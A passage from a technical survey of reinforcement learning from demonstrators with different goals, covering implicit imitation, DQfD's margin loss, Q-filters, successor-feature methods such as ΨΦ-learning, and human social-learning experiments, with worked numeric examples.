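A preference constraint misled the third learner into ranking Left above Right. With implicit imitation, it learns only that it can reach the market and that doing so is worth 2, and it concludes nothing about Right. Once it has tried Right and collected 6, its estimate for the junction rises to 6 and the demonstrator's route no longer affects that estimate.

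But the learner does have to try Right. Price and Boutilier start all values low so that a route the demonstrator has revealed looks more attractive than an unknown one. Suppose the learner gives an untried turn a value of 0, picks a turn at random on one trip in ten, and otherwise takes the turn with the higher value. It then has a 5 per cent chance of going Right on each trip, and about an 8 per cent chance of still not having done so after 50. If it stopped exploring then without having tried Right, it would go Left forever and lose 4 on every trip, just as if it had adopted the false constraint.

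Price and Boutilier acknowledge this bias. The learner is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if exploration fades slowly, but in practice engineers reduce it faster to benefit sooner from the demonstrator. They argue that if a problem is hard enough to call for imitation, an unaided learner would probably not have found the better policy either. This argument is reasonable for a long maze but weak for a junction with two roads.

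### Tests on grids and mazes

In Price and Boutilier's experiments, a learner crosses a grid of squares to reach a goal worth 1 and then returns to the start. It has four actions, does not know at first what each one does, and sometimes moves in an unintended direction. Price and Boutilier compared the learner with an otherwise identical control agent that had no demonstrator. They counted how many times each reached the goal per 1,000 steps and averaged the counts over ten runs. The demonstrators followed nearly optimal policies.

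On an open 10-by-10 grid, where 10 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction, the imitating learner improved much sooner than the control agent, although both ended with the same values. Its advantage was larger on a 13-by-13 grid. When 40 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

The difference was much larger in a maze of 25 by 25 squares with 286 obstacles. The best route took 133 steps, with dead ends of up to 22 steps branching off it. The imitating learner had reliable values after about 20,000 steps, when the control agent had not yet reached the goal. The control agent took about 200,000 steps to reach a rate of four goals per 1,000 steps, when the best possible rate was about six. The first published account of the experiment, Price and Boutilier's *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1999), gives 150,000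 steps instead of 200,000.

In those tests, the demonstrator was solving the learner's own problem, so preference constraints might have worked too. Another experiment gave the two agents different destinations. The learner could reach its goal by a long detour or a narrow shortcut, but stepping on the squares along the shortcut's edges sent it back to the start. A beginner making random moves almost never got through. The demonstrator used the shortcut to travel between two other places, without passing through the learner's goal.

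Both the learner and the control agent found the detour first. The learner then used its observations of the demonstrator to take the shortcut, and nearly doubled its rate of reaching the goal. Preference constraints from the same demonstrator would have favoured staying on its path even where the learner had to leave it. If the demonstrator had gone through the shortcut the other way, observing it would not have helped unless the learner knew that moves were reversible.

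A learner can also watch several demonstrators and, in each state, consider the one whose move is worth most by the learner's own rewards. In one test, two demonstrators had different starting points and destinations, and only one finished at the learner's goal. The learner combined parts of both routes with some exploration of its own and learned much faster than the control agent. Unlike Ann and Ben, these demonstrators need not share an objective with each other or with the learner.

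The confidence test was necessary in an environment designed to fool the learner. Four squares had a reward of 5, but obstacles made them unreachable. The demonstrator stayed well away from them, so the learner had no evidence of where the demonstrator's move would lead from nearby squares and assumed that it might lead to the reward. The learner consistently got stuck beside these squares without the test, but with it consistently escaped and did only slightly worse than the control agent.

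### When the learner cannot follow

The lower bound depends on the learner being able to reproduce the demonstrator's moves. If it cannot, V_m may be higher than any value it can achieve, and it may keep returning to a state whose apparent value it cannot obtain. The confidence test does not prevent this, because the learner may have observed the demonstrator make the move many times.

Price and Boutilier's *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions* (2001) therefore added a check for whether the learner has any action with the same outcomes as the demonstrator's. If it has none, the learner drops the demonstrator's move from its calculation. They tested this with a demonstrator that moved north, south, east and west and learners that could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. The learner with the check reached its best rate soonest. The learner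 without it often got stuck trying to go east and fell behind even the control agent.

Dropping the move can discard too much, since the learner could still get east by going north-east and then south. In another test, the agents had to cross a river three squares wide, with a penalty of 0.2 per step, to reach a goal worth 1. The demonstrator crossed with a move the learner could not make. A learner with only the check gave up and avoided the river. Another learner searched for a detour of up to three steps around the impossible move, lost reward for a while, and then found a way across. The control agent reached the goal only once in ten runs.

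### Fracture

The shortcut experiment was a favourable case, because the demonstrator's route happened to be useful. To predict when different objectives will cause more difficulty, Price and Boutilier proposed a measure they call *fracture*. They call a state *disputed* if the two agents' optimal policies choose different actions there. Fracture, written Φ, is the average distance in steps from a disputed state to the nearest undisputed one:

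Φ = (sum of those distances) / (number of disputed states)

Five disputed states in a row, with undisputed states at both ends, have distances of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, so Φ = 1.8. Eleven in a row give 3.3, while eleven isolated ones give 1. Fracture is therefore high when the agents disagree over long stretches, which the learner must cross without useful guidance.

To test the measure, Price and Boutilier built four environments in which the way to the goal repeatedly splits into an upper and a lower branch that later rejoin. The demonstrator had learned with penalties on the lower branches, so it always took the upper ones. The learner's penalties were on the upper branches, so it should always have taken the lower ones. All routes had the same total length, but longer branches gave a higher fracture. They also adjusted the penalties so that an ordinary learner would need about the same number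 of steps to solve each environment.

The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which the imitating learner found its own best policy. Price and Boutilier ran only some of the combinations.

| Setting | Fracture 0.5 | Fracture 1.7 | Fracture 3.5 | Fracture 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 70 | – | – | – |
| 0.005 | 90 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.001 | – | 80 | – | – |
| 0.0005 | – | 90 | 30 | 30 |
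| 0.0001 | – | 90 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.00005 | – | – | – | 100 |
| 0.00001 | – | – | – | 100 |

The first column gives the setting labelled "initial exploration rate" in the original table. Success rises as this setting falls, yet Price and Boutilier conclude that higher fracture requires *more* exploration. The two are consistent if the setting is the speed at which exploration fades, so that smaller numbers mean more exploration overall.

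On that reading, the pattern is clear despite the small number of runs. At a setting of 0.005, the learner succeeded in nine of ten runs when fracture was 0.5 and in none when it was 1.7. At the highest fracture, it needed a setting of 0.00005 or below to succeed every time.

The lowest fracture in the table, 0.5, is also odd. A disputed state is at least one step from an undisputed one, so the formula can't give a value below 1. Price and Boutilier say that a long shared path lowers fracture, which suggests that they averaged over all states and counted undisputed ones as zero.

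The results show that an imitating learner needs more exploration when the disagreement covers longer stretches. They do not establish whether watching this demonstrator was worse than learning alone, because the table has no figures for an unaided learner at the same settings. Fracture also has limited use as a warning, since calculating it requires both agents' optimal policies, and a learner that already knew its own optimal policy would not need a demonstrator.

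### What the learner needs in exchange

Implicit imitation and preference constraints make different demands:

| | Preference constraints | Implicit imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Must both agents rank the options alike? | yes | no |
| Must the demonstrator choose well? | yes, at least usually | no |
| Must the learner know its own reward? | no | yes |
| Must the learner know which action the demonstrator took? | yes, or at least which outcome it chose over which others | no |
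| Must the learner be able to do what the demonstrator did? | yes | yes, or find a way round |

Price and Boutilier consider it realistic to assume that the learner knows its reward. A designer can often write a test for whether a state is good without being able to describe how the environment works or what the best policy is. This is true for a delivery company with a list of customers, but much less so for the crane, because the designer would have to specify the trade-off between speed and swing before training a controller by implicit imitation.

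The method also discards evidence that would be useful if the two objectives agreed. The learner that values Left at 10 and Right at 6 could have inferred from the demonstrator's choice that Right is no better. With implicit imitation it has to find this out for itself, receiving 4 less each time it turns Right. If the road to the right ended at a cliff, the loss could be far larger, and an expert's avoidance of that road would be a valuable warning to a learner with the same objective.

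Even without that inference, a demonstrator is more useful when its objective is similar to the learner's. It spends its time in states that matter to the learner, so the learner gets observations where it needs them. A demonstrator with unrelated aims provides equally true information, but much of it concerns states the learner has no reason to visit. A similar objective also makes the lower bound tighter. At the junction, the learner that shares the demonstrator's objective gets a bound of 10, which equals the value of its best policy. The misled learner gets a bound of 2, although its best policy is worth 6.

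Price and Boutilier suggested in 1999 that a demonstrator's failures might be worth studying too, although they did not test this. A van that drives into a flooded lane shows other drivers where the flood is. However, the update in step 3 takes the best available option, so a bad outcome does not affect the result. To benefit from the van's mistake, the learner would also have to work out which of its own actions leads to the flood.

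Later research has often kept the restriction to observed states but left out the learner's own reward. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) survey methods that learn from states without actions. They set aside work that combines demonstrations with rewards from the environment and concentrate on methods that reproduce the expert's behaviour, for example by visiting each state as often as the expert does. These methods can cope with a demonstrator whose body moves differently from the learner's. However, they serve the learner only if its objective is congruent with the demonstrator's, since a company that sent its vans down the same streets as a competitor's would be serving the competitor's customers.

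Research on *world models*, which predict how an environment will respond to actions, is closer to Price and Boutilier's approach. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that such a model can learn mostly from videos that don't record the actions taken. In one test, the model had action records from only one of the three worlds in the game Minecraft. On two measures of image quality, its predictions for the other two worlds scored 76 and 80 per cent as high as those of a model trained with all the actions.

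*Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) describes a similar model that needed about a tenth as many recordings with actions as conventional methods, and then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy. In both cases, a small sample of recorded actions lets the learner connect what it has seen others do with what it can do itself. Price and Boutilier's learner had to make that connection by experiment.

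### Rewards that partly agree

If the learner does not know its own reward, Price and Boutilier suggest that it could learn which features of a state tend to bring rewards and use them to estimate the reward in states where it has seen only the demonstrator. For example, a company that has found streets with restaurants profitable can estimate the value of a restaurant street that only its competitor has visited. The learner still evaluates the demonstrator's experience using its own reward.

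They also propose, as a challenge for future research, combining implicit imitation with inverse reinforcement learning. The learner would infer the demonstrator's rewards and treat them as partial evidence about its own, according to how strongly it believes the two are correlated. They give no formula, but a simple version shows how this could work. Suppose the rewards of different streets have the same average μ and the same spread for both companies, and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If the competitor's reward for a street is R_D, the learner should expect its own to be

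μ + ρ(R_D − μ)

Let μ be 2 and R_D be 10. With ρ = 1, the learner expects 10 and has in effect adopted the competitor's reward function. With ρ = 0, it expects 2, as it does for any other street, so the competitor's preference makes no difference. With ρ = 0.5, it expects 6, which might make the street worth a trial visit.

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) develops a related idea for several tasks with different reward functions. It assumes that these functions all come from one unknown distribution, which it estimates from the demonstrations. If a learner's own reward function came from the same distribution, the estimate would give the learner some information about that function, even if it did not share any demonstrator's objective.

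The learner cannot infer the correlation from the competitor's behaviour alone, because the competitor would behave the same way whatever the learner wanted. That behaviour also doesn't fully determine R_D, because of shaping. The learner would need assumptions that settle R_D, and it would then have to compare R_D with rewards it had collected itself on some of the streets. If the competitor's favourite streets had usually been profitable for the learner too, the learner would have reason to try another street the competitor favoured.

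## Deep Q-learning from demonstrations: preference constraints beside the learner's own reward

Implicit imitation uses the learner's reward but not the demonstrator's preferences. A learner can use both, as Utgoff and Clouse's I1 did in 1991. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) applied this combination to neural networks that play Atari games. Its algorithm, DQfD, learns action values from the game score and also uses a human player's choices as preference constraints on those values.

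### A margin for the demonstrated action

DQfD builds on *deep Q-learning*, which uses TD learning to train a neural network that takes the game screen as input and outputs a value for each of 18 possible actions.

This goes wrong when the only data are recordings of a person. The recordings contain no information about the actions the person did not take, so the network's values for those actions are arbitrary. TD learning uses the highest value in the next state, which may be one of the arbitrary ones, and passes it back to earlier states. Hester and colleagues therefore added a *margin loss*, a penalty that training tries to reduce to zero:

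max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrated action, and l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the network gives the demonstrated action a value of 3 and the only other action a value of 4. The terms in brackets are 3 and 4.8, so the loss is 4.8 − 3 = 1.8. The loss reaches zero only when the demonstrated action's value is at least 0.8 higher than the other's. Even if the two actions are equally good, the loss forces a gap between the values the network gives them.

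Training has two stages:

1. The network makes 750,000 updates on the recordings before it plays at all. It minimises the sum of four losses: a TD loss over one step, a TD loss over ten steps, the margin loss and a penalty on large network weights.
2. The learner plays, and trains on a mixture of its own experience and the recordings. The margin loss applies only to the recordings, which stay in the learner's memory permanently.

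### Forty-two games

A person provided demonstrations by playing each of 42 games between three and twelve times. Hester and colleagues compared DQfD with a similar learner that had no demonstrations and with a network that only copied the person. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the learner without demonstrations on 41 games, and that learner took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the person's worst demonstration in 29 games and the best in 14. The copying network did not match the best demonstration in any game.

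The long-run results were more even. Judged by each learner's best stretch of three million steps, the unaided learner scored higher on 22 of the 42 games. Many of the differences were small, but some were very large in one direction or the other:

| Game | Best demonstration | DQfD | Unaided learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 |
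| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Road Runner | 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 |
| Gopher | 22,520 | 7,810 | 12,003 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |

Demonstrations helped most in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a beginner almost never scores, but they may have held the learner back in Video Pinball.

In tests on Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, Hester and colleagues also removed individual losses. Without the margin loss, the learner started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. Removing the ten-step TD loss lowered early scores nearly as much. DQfD did unusually well on both games, so these tests cannot show whether the margin loss was harmful in a game like Video Pinball.

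### The player's aims and the game's score

Hester and colleagues tried to make the learner's objective agree with the demonstrator's. Earlier Atari learners capped every reward at 1, so in Private Eye a reward of 10 points counted as much as one of 25,000, a difference the demonstrator presumably cared about. DQfD instead converts a reward r to log(1 + |r|), keeping the original sign, which gives 2.4 for 10 points and 10.1 for 25,000.

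This is closer to the player's objective but not identical to it. Five rewards of 10 points add up to 12.0 for the learner, more than it gets for a single reward of 25,000. The learner probably also discounts future rewards more steeply than the player does. Its discount factor is 0.99 per step and it takes about 15 steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for 22 per cent of its size.

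In Road Runner, learning programs usually find a way to score points that differs greatly from how people play. The demonstrator either did not know this method or was not simply maximising the score. DQfD still found high-scoring play and, after 36 million steps, did about as well as the unaided learner. Road Runner had the fewest recorded moves of any game, 5,574, which may have limited the constraints' influence.

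There is more direct evidence that people want something other than the score, although it comes from judges rather than players. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reused Hester and colleagues' demonstrations but replaced the game score with a reward function learned from comparisons between short clips. In Montezuma's Revenge, human judges penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the learner became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. A player with the same priorities would supply false constraints to a learner rewarded only for points.

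### When the two signals disagree

Suppose that in some state the demonstrated action really earns the learner 3 and another action earns it 4. The TD loss pulls the two estimates, Q_E and Q_b, toward these numbers, while the margin loss pushes Q_E above Q_b. In a simplified version with fixed targets, the learner minimises

(Q_E − 3)² + w(Q_b − 4)² + λ × (margin loss)

where λ is the weight on the margin loss and w is the amount of data on the other action relative to the demonstrated one.

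| λ | w | Q_E | Q_b | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | other |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.25 | 3.75 | other |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | tie |
| 1.8 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | demonstrated |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.16 | 2.36 | demonstrated |

With equal data on both actions, the learner's rewards can outweigh the constraint if the other action is better by more than λ, which DQfD sets to 1. But the data are unlikely to be equal, because once the demonstrated action has the highest value, the learner tries others only when it explores. It explores by picking a random action on 1 per cent of moves, so it tries any particular alternative about once in 1,800 visits. The last row is closer to what happens in practice, because the false constraint keeps the learner from collecting the evidence that would overturn it.

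The error also spreads to earlier states, because TD learning passes back a value of 3.16 when it should pass back 4. The demonstrator may never have visited some of these states.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2018) observed a learner getting stuck in this way. They demonstrated the longer of two paths to a goal on a small grid. DQfD learned the longer path and kept to it even after practising on the grid. Their own method has no margin loss. When it raises the value of a demonstrated action, it holds down the values of the alternatives, but the rewards determine the size and direction of each change. It also started with the longer path, but switched to the shorter one after practice.

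They also tested both methods in a driving simulator, after replacing 30 per cent of the demonstrator's actions with the ones it rated worst. DQfD's performance fell, though less than that of behavioural cloning, and their method performed best. The demonstrators in these tests pursued the learner's goal inefficiently, but a demonstrator with a different goal would create the same conflict between the two losses.

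### Fading the constraint

One remedy is to reduce the weight on the margin loss on a fixed schedule as the learner gains experience, but this removes helpful constraints as well as harmful ones. When Ibarz and colleagues tried it, scores rose in Enduro, where the human player had been poor, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as the constraint faded.

Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, proved that a permanent penalty for departing from an imperfect demonstrator can make the learner settle on a policy that is not the best by its own reward. They replaced the penalty with a limit. The learner maximises its own reward while keeping its behaviour within a set distance of the demonstrator's, and that distance grows by a fixed percentage each round. Inside the limit, the demonstrations have no influence.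 A wide enough finite limit always includes the learner's best policy, but if the demonstrator wanted something very different, that limit might be so wide that it provided hardly any guidance.

### Filtering by the learner's own estimates

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) used a *Q-filter* to select which demonstrated actions the learner copies. The learner, a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks, has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates their values from the learner's reward. The actor copies a demonstrated action only if the critic's estimate for it is higher than for the actor's own choice. For example, if the estimates are 3 for the demonstrated action and 4 for the actor's choice, the actor does not copy the demonstration.

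After 100 demonstrations and further practice, the arm stacked three blocks in 99 per cent of attempts, compared with 1 per cent for behavioural cloning. The arm learned more slowly without the filter, but the filter's effect was mixed with taller towers.

In principle, the Q-filter also handles a demonstrator with different aims, because the critic uses the learner's reward. But the filter works only as well as the critic. A preference constraint would improve the critic most where it ranks two actions wrongly, but the filter discards the constraint in those cases. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) reports worse results with a Q-filter than with a smoothly decreasing weight, and suggests that the critic's early errors contributed.

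*Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) therefore replaces the yes-or-no filter with a weight. In one version, the weight is the probability that the demonstrated action is better, given the uncertainty of the estimates. Suppose the estimates are 3 for the demonstrated action and 4 for the alternative, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The demonstrated action then has a 24 per cent chance of being better, so it keeps some influence. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the chance is only 0.02 per cent.

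A similar test can be used to decide when a teacher should take over from a student. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, give the example of a cautious teacher that follows a slow car while the student wants to overtake. If the teacher intervenes whenever the two disagree, the student can never overtake. In their method, the teacher intervenes only when the student's action would reduce the expected reward by more than a set amount, which allows safe overtaking.

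A learner can also reject useful parts of a demonstration. *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (2022) considers an expert whose task is similar but not identical to the learner's. A learner that follows this expert may never reach its own reward. If so, it assigns a low value to the whole demonstrated route and avoids even the part that leads in the right direction. The paper proposes adding rewards along the route to guide the learner toward the goal, then leaving it free to explore once it is near.

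### What later methods kept

DQfD is now mainly of historical interest, but its components are still in use. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) lists permanent storage of demonstrations, pre-training, Q-filters and imitation losses that fade among the established options. *VLingNav* (2026), a navigation system, is trained to minimise a fixed weighted sum of a reward loss and an imitation loss.

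Other recent methods weight each piece of data separately. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses a learned value model to reduce the influence of mistakes within a demonstration, so that a robot can learn from the rest of it. One of the methods tested in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) keeps the robot's own moves only if they turn out sufficiently better than the value model predicted. It gives every demonstrated move full weight, which assumes that the demonstrator was right.

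*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes two further options. The learner can keep only the demonstrations with the highest total reward. If that total is calculated with the learner's own reward, this protects it from a demonstrator with other aims. Alternatively, the learner can learn which actions lead to which outcomes and then specify the desired outcome, which resembles implicit imitation.

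### A demonstrator with fewer options

A false constraint can also arise when both agents want the same thing but the demonstrator could not take the better action. Price and Boutilier dealt with learners that could not follow their demonstrators, while Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, studied learners that can do things their demonstrators cannot. For example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be able to move it along only one axis at a time, while the robot can move along all of them at once.

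In Li and colleagues' simplest test, the demonstrator crosses a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right and can move only up, down, left and right. The learner can also move diagonally. The demonstrator starts by moving right, so a margin loss would rank Right above all seven other actions, including four diagonals that weren't available to the demonstrator. A learner that had a list of the demonstrator's available moves could leave the diagonals out of the comparison, but Li and colleagues allow for cases where it has no such list.

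Their method ignores the demonstrator's actions and infers a reward from the states it passed through:

1. A network learns a *proximity* score for each demonstrated state. The goal scores 1, and each step further back multiplies the score by a constant such as 0.95.
2. The learner's reward for a move is the resulting change in proximity.
3. When the learner leaves the demonstrated route and later reaches another state whose score is reliable, the method fills in the scores between the two as steady progress. It judges reliability by how much the network's answer varies when random parts of the network are switched off.

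Suppose the learner leaves the route 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it eight moves later, 4 steps from the goal. Each move of this shortcut counts as two steps of progress, so the midpoint gets the score of a state 12 steps from the goal, which is 0.54. An earlier version of the method pushed the scores of all the learner's own states toward zero, so taking a shortcut looked like moving away from the goal.

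| Task | Demonstrator's limit | Demonstrator | Best alternative method | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | no diagonal moves | 32 steps | more than 32 steps | 25.2 steps |
| Simulated maze | a tenth of full acceleration | 264 steps | 113 steps | 103 steps |
| Real robot arm lifting a cube | one axis at a time | – | 100 seconds (cloning) | 12 seconds |

The shortest route across the grid takes 24 steps. In the maze, the earlier proximity method already achieved the 113 steps, so most of the improvement there came from leaving the demonstrator's actions out of the reward. On the grid, the improvement came from filling in the scores, because the shortcut was far from anything the demonstrator had visited.

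The method still assumes a shared goal, because it gives the highest score to the state where the demonstration ends. It also needs a task with a definite end state. A learner with a different goal would still go to the demonstrator's end state, probably faster than the demonstrator did.

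## Two studies of learning from agents with different goals

A self-driving car on a motorway can record the decisions of hundreds of drivers, few of whom share its destination or driving style. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for such situations, ΨΦ-learning (pronounced "sci-fi"), which learns from other agents' choices without assuming that they share the learner's objective or choose well. The learner's recordings include the other agents' states and actions and identify each agent, but they do not include rewards.

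### Separating outcomes from preferences

Like Abbeel and Ng's method, ΨΦ-learning treats an agent's reward at each step as a weighted sum of a list of features, Φ(s, a). For a delivery van, these might be the numbers of restaurants and offices it serves. The weights form the agent's *preference vector*, w. The *successor features* Ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of the features if an agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Applying the same weights to these totals gives the action value:

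Q(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) · w

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced this technique so that a program could reuse old policies on new tasks. A policy's totals don't depend on who evaluates it, so replacing w gives the policy's value to a different agent.

Suppose a competitor's van can take Hill Road or River Road from a depot. On either road, it first serves one restaurant and one office. Hill Road then leads to ten offices, and River Road to ten restaurants. With a discount factor of 0.9, River Road's totals are 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 restaurants and 1 office.

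| Route | Restaurants | Offices | Value to the competitor, with weights 0.1 and 0.5 | Value to the learner, with weights 0.8 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Road | 1 | 10 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| River Road | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 8.1 |

If the competitor is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it takes Hill Road on about 97 per cent of trips. A preference constraint would make the learner rank Hill Road higher too. But the competitor's occasional trips along River Road let the learner estimate that road's totals. By applying its own weights to those totals, the learner can work out that River Road is much better for it.

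When there are several demonstrators, the learner uses its own weights to estimate the value of each action under every demonstrator's policy and under its own policy. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule is called *generalised policy improvement*. If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is worth at least as much to the learner as any of the policies it compared.

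Price and Boutilier's implicit imitation also evaluates a demonstrator's behaviour by the learner's reward, but it uses the demonstrator's choices only to learn where actions lead. ΨΦ-learning also uses those choices to learn which features matter.

### Learning the features from choices

No engineer supplies the features. The method trains neural networks to find them, repeating four steps:

1. For each demonstrator k, it adjusts the successor features Ψ_k and the preference vector w_k until they predict the demonstrator's choices, on the assumption that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational.
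2. It adjusts the features to agree with those totals, so that Φ(s, a) = Ψ_k(s, a) − γΨ_k(s′, a′). On River Road, this gives (10, 1) − 0.9 × (10, 0) = (1, 1), the restaurant and office the van serves first.
3. It adjusts the same features, together with the learner's own preference vector, to match the rewards the learner has collected.
4. It trains the learner's own successor features by TD learning.

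Filos and colleagues call the first two steps *inverse temporal difference learning* because they work out rewards from values that explain the choices, whereas ordinary TD learning works out values from rewards.

The rule the learner uses to pick its actions does not include the demonstrators' preference vectors. They only help explain the choices from which the method learns the features. The competitor's choices at the depot show that it values an office 0.4 more than a restaurant, but the learner would take River Road whatever that number was.

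This also makes the usual ambiguity of inferred rewards less harmful. Filos and colleagues prove that their method recovers each demonstrator's reward only up to scale and potential-based shaping. But the learner evaluates routes by its own reward, which step 3 ties to rewards it has received. It depends on the networks to generalise correctly to places it has never visited.

### Drivers, fruit and coins

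Filos and colleagues tested ΨΦ-learning in a motorway simulator with three kinds of traffic. When the other drivers had the learner's goal, methods that copied them learned fastest, and ΨΦ-learning was competitive. When the other cars stood still, copying failed, while ΨΦ-learning did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. When the other drivers preferred various speeds, lanes and following distances, ΨΦ-learning clearly outperformed every alternative. The last case matters most for real traffic, but each result is an average of only three runs.

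The learner watched three agents play FruitBot, a game it sees only as an image. One agent collected fruit and other objects, one avoided fruit and collected the other objects, and one acted at random. ΨΦ-learning again did best, although no single agent was a good model to copy.

The quality of the inferred rewards varied between environments. Filos and colleagues trained new agents on these rewards and compared them with agents trained on the true rewards. The new agents achieved 92 per cent of the full score at a simulated roundabout and 77 per cent in CoinGrid, a small grid with coloured coins. In FruitBot they achieved only 35 per cent, slightly less than behavioural cloning.

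In another CoinGrid test, the learner watched agents collect red or green coins, then faced new tasks itself. It scored the maximum of 1 immediately when both colours earned a reward. It started at 0.2 when one colour earned a reward and the other a penalty, and at −0.4 when both earned penalties. After one practice episode, it reached the maximum on every task, because it only had to estimate a new preference vector. A competing imitation method needed 100 episodes.

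Sharing features also helped the learner predict what others would do. At the roundabout, behavioural cloning predicted just over 80 per cent of other drivers' actions in new recordings. ΨΦ-learning reached about 95 per cent after training on several tasks of its own.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. If all the estimates are exact and the demonstrators are optimal, the learner's loss is at most

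2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × (distance from its preference vector to the nearest demonstrator's)

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list at any step. For the two vans, φ_max is 10 and the distance is 0.81, so the bound is about 161, although neither route is worth more than 8.1 to the learner. The bound is informative only when the two preference vectors are almost the same.

### What must still be shared

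The learner and the demonstrators can have different preference vectors, but they must act in the same environment, and the features must be able to express all their rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that successor features make it possible to evaluate a policy for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, but not for other rewards. If the vans' only feature were the total number of customers, both roads would have a total of 11, and no weight could distinguish them.

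Filos and colleagues found that ΨΦ-learning performed poorly with too few features, but that having more than enough made little difference. They used four features in CoinGrid, eight in the motorway environment and 64 in FruitBot.

The method also depends on which roads the competitor has taken. If the competitor had never taken River Road, the totals for that road would be guesses, and the learner might choose it because of an overestimate. To reduce this risk, Filos and colleagues train two estimates and have the learner act on the more pessimistic one. The method assumes that each demonstrator's preferences stay fixed, and it does not deal with drivers who try to outwit one another.

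### Searching for different salts

A tourist reading restaurant ratings cannot infer every reviewer's preferences. Experiments on how people learn from one another rarely include this difficulty, because most of them give everyone the same goal, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) points out. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (2024), Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues gave people rewards that were similar but not identical.

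Participants worked in groups of four. Each searched a grid of 121 tiles and had 14 clicks per round to collect as much reward as possible. The instructions presented them as scientists gathering salt from alien oceans, each interested in a different salt. Neighbouring tiles had similar rewards, and the rewards on any two participants' grids had a correlation of about 0.6. The richest areas were therefore usually in the same region for everyone, but each person had a different best tile. Participants knew that the salts were correlated, and they could see the others' choices and rewards.

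Witt and colleagues compared four models of how people use this information:

| Model | What another person's result changes |
|---|---|
| Asocial learning | nothing |
| Decision biasing | the chance of choosing the same tile |
| Value shaping | the value of that tile |
| Social generalisation | the reward expected from that tile and its neighbours |

Social generalisation treats another person's reward as a noisier measurement of one's own. For a single tile, it works as follows:

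new expectation = μ + (y − μ) × v / (v + σ²)

Here μ is the reward the learner expected, v is the variance of that expectation, y is the reward it observed and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the learner expects 50 and sees someone earn 90. If σ² is three times v, the expectation rises by a quarter of the difference, to 60. If the learner had earned the 90 itself, with almost no noise, the expectation would rise to nearly 90.

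| Participants | Correlation between grids | Best-fitting model | Probability that it fits more people than any other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.6 | social generalisation | 0.98 |
| 156 | 0.1 | asocial learning | more than 0.99 |
| 132, in alternating solo and group rounds | 0.6 | social generalisation | 0.94 |

The last row refers to the group rounds, in which participants scored higher than when they searched alone. The experiment with the lower correlation used the same instructions, so the instructions alone do not explain why people used one another's results.

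When someone else found a high reward, participants became more likely to try that tile, but the increase was about twice as large for the tiles next to it. Only social generalisation predicted this. Simulated populations also evolved over 500 generations to consist entirely of social generalisers when the correlation was about 0.6. People discounted others' results more heavily than was optimal in the simulations, with a noise setting of about 12.6 rather than about 3.3.

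Participants could see rewards, so they did not have to infer from another person's choice how much that person valued it. The experiment therefore tests only how participants infer their own values from another person's, which is the step where the assumption that both people have the same objective enters.

### Treating a choice as a reward

Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, had tested a more direct use of choices. Their participants repeatedly chose between two symbols that won or lost a point with different probabilities. On some turns, they saw which symbol another player picked but not whether it won. According to value shaping, people then raise their own value for the chosen symbol, d, as if it had just won:

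Q(d) ← Q(d) + α[1 − Q(d)]

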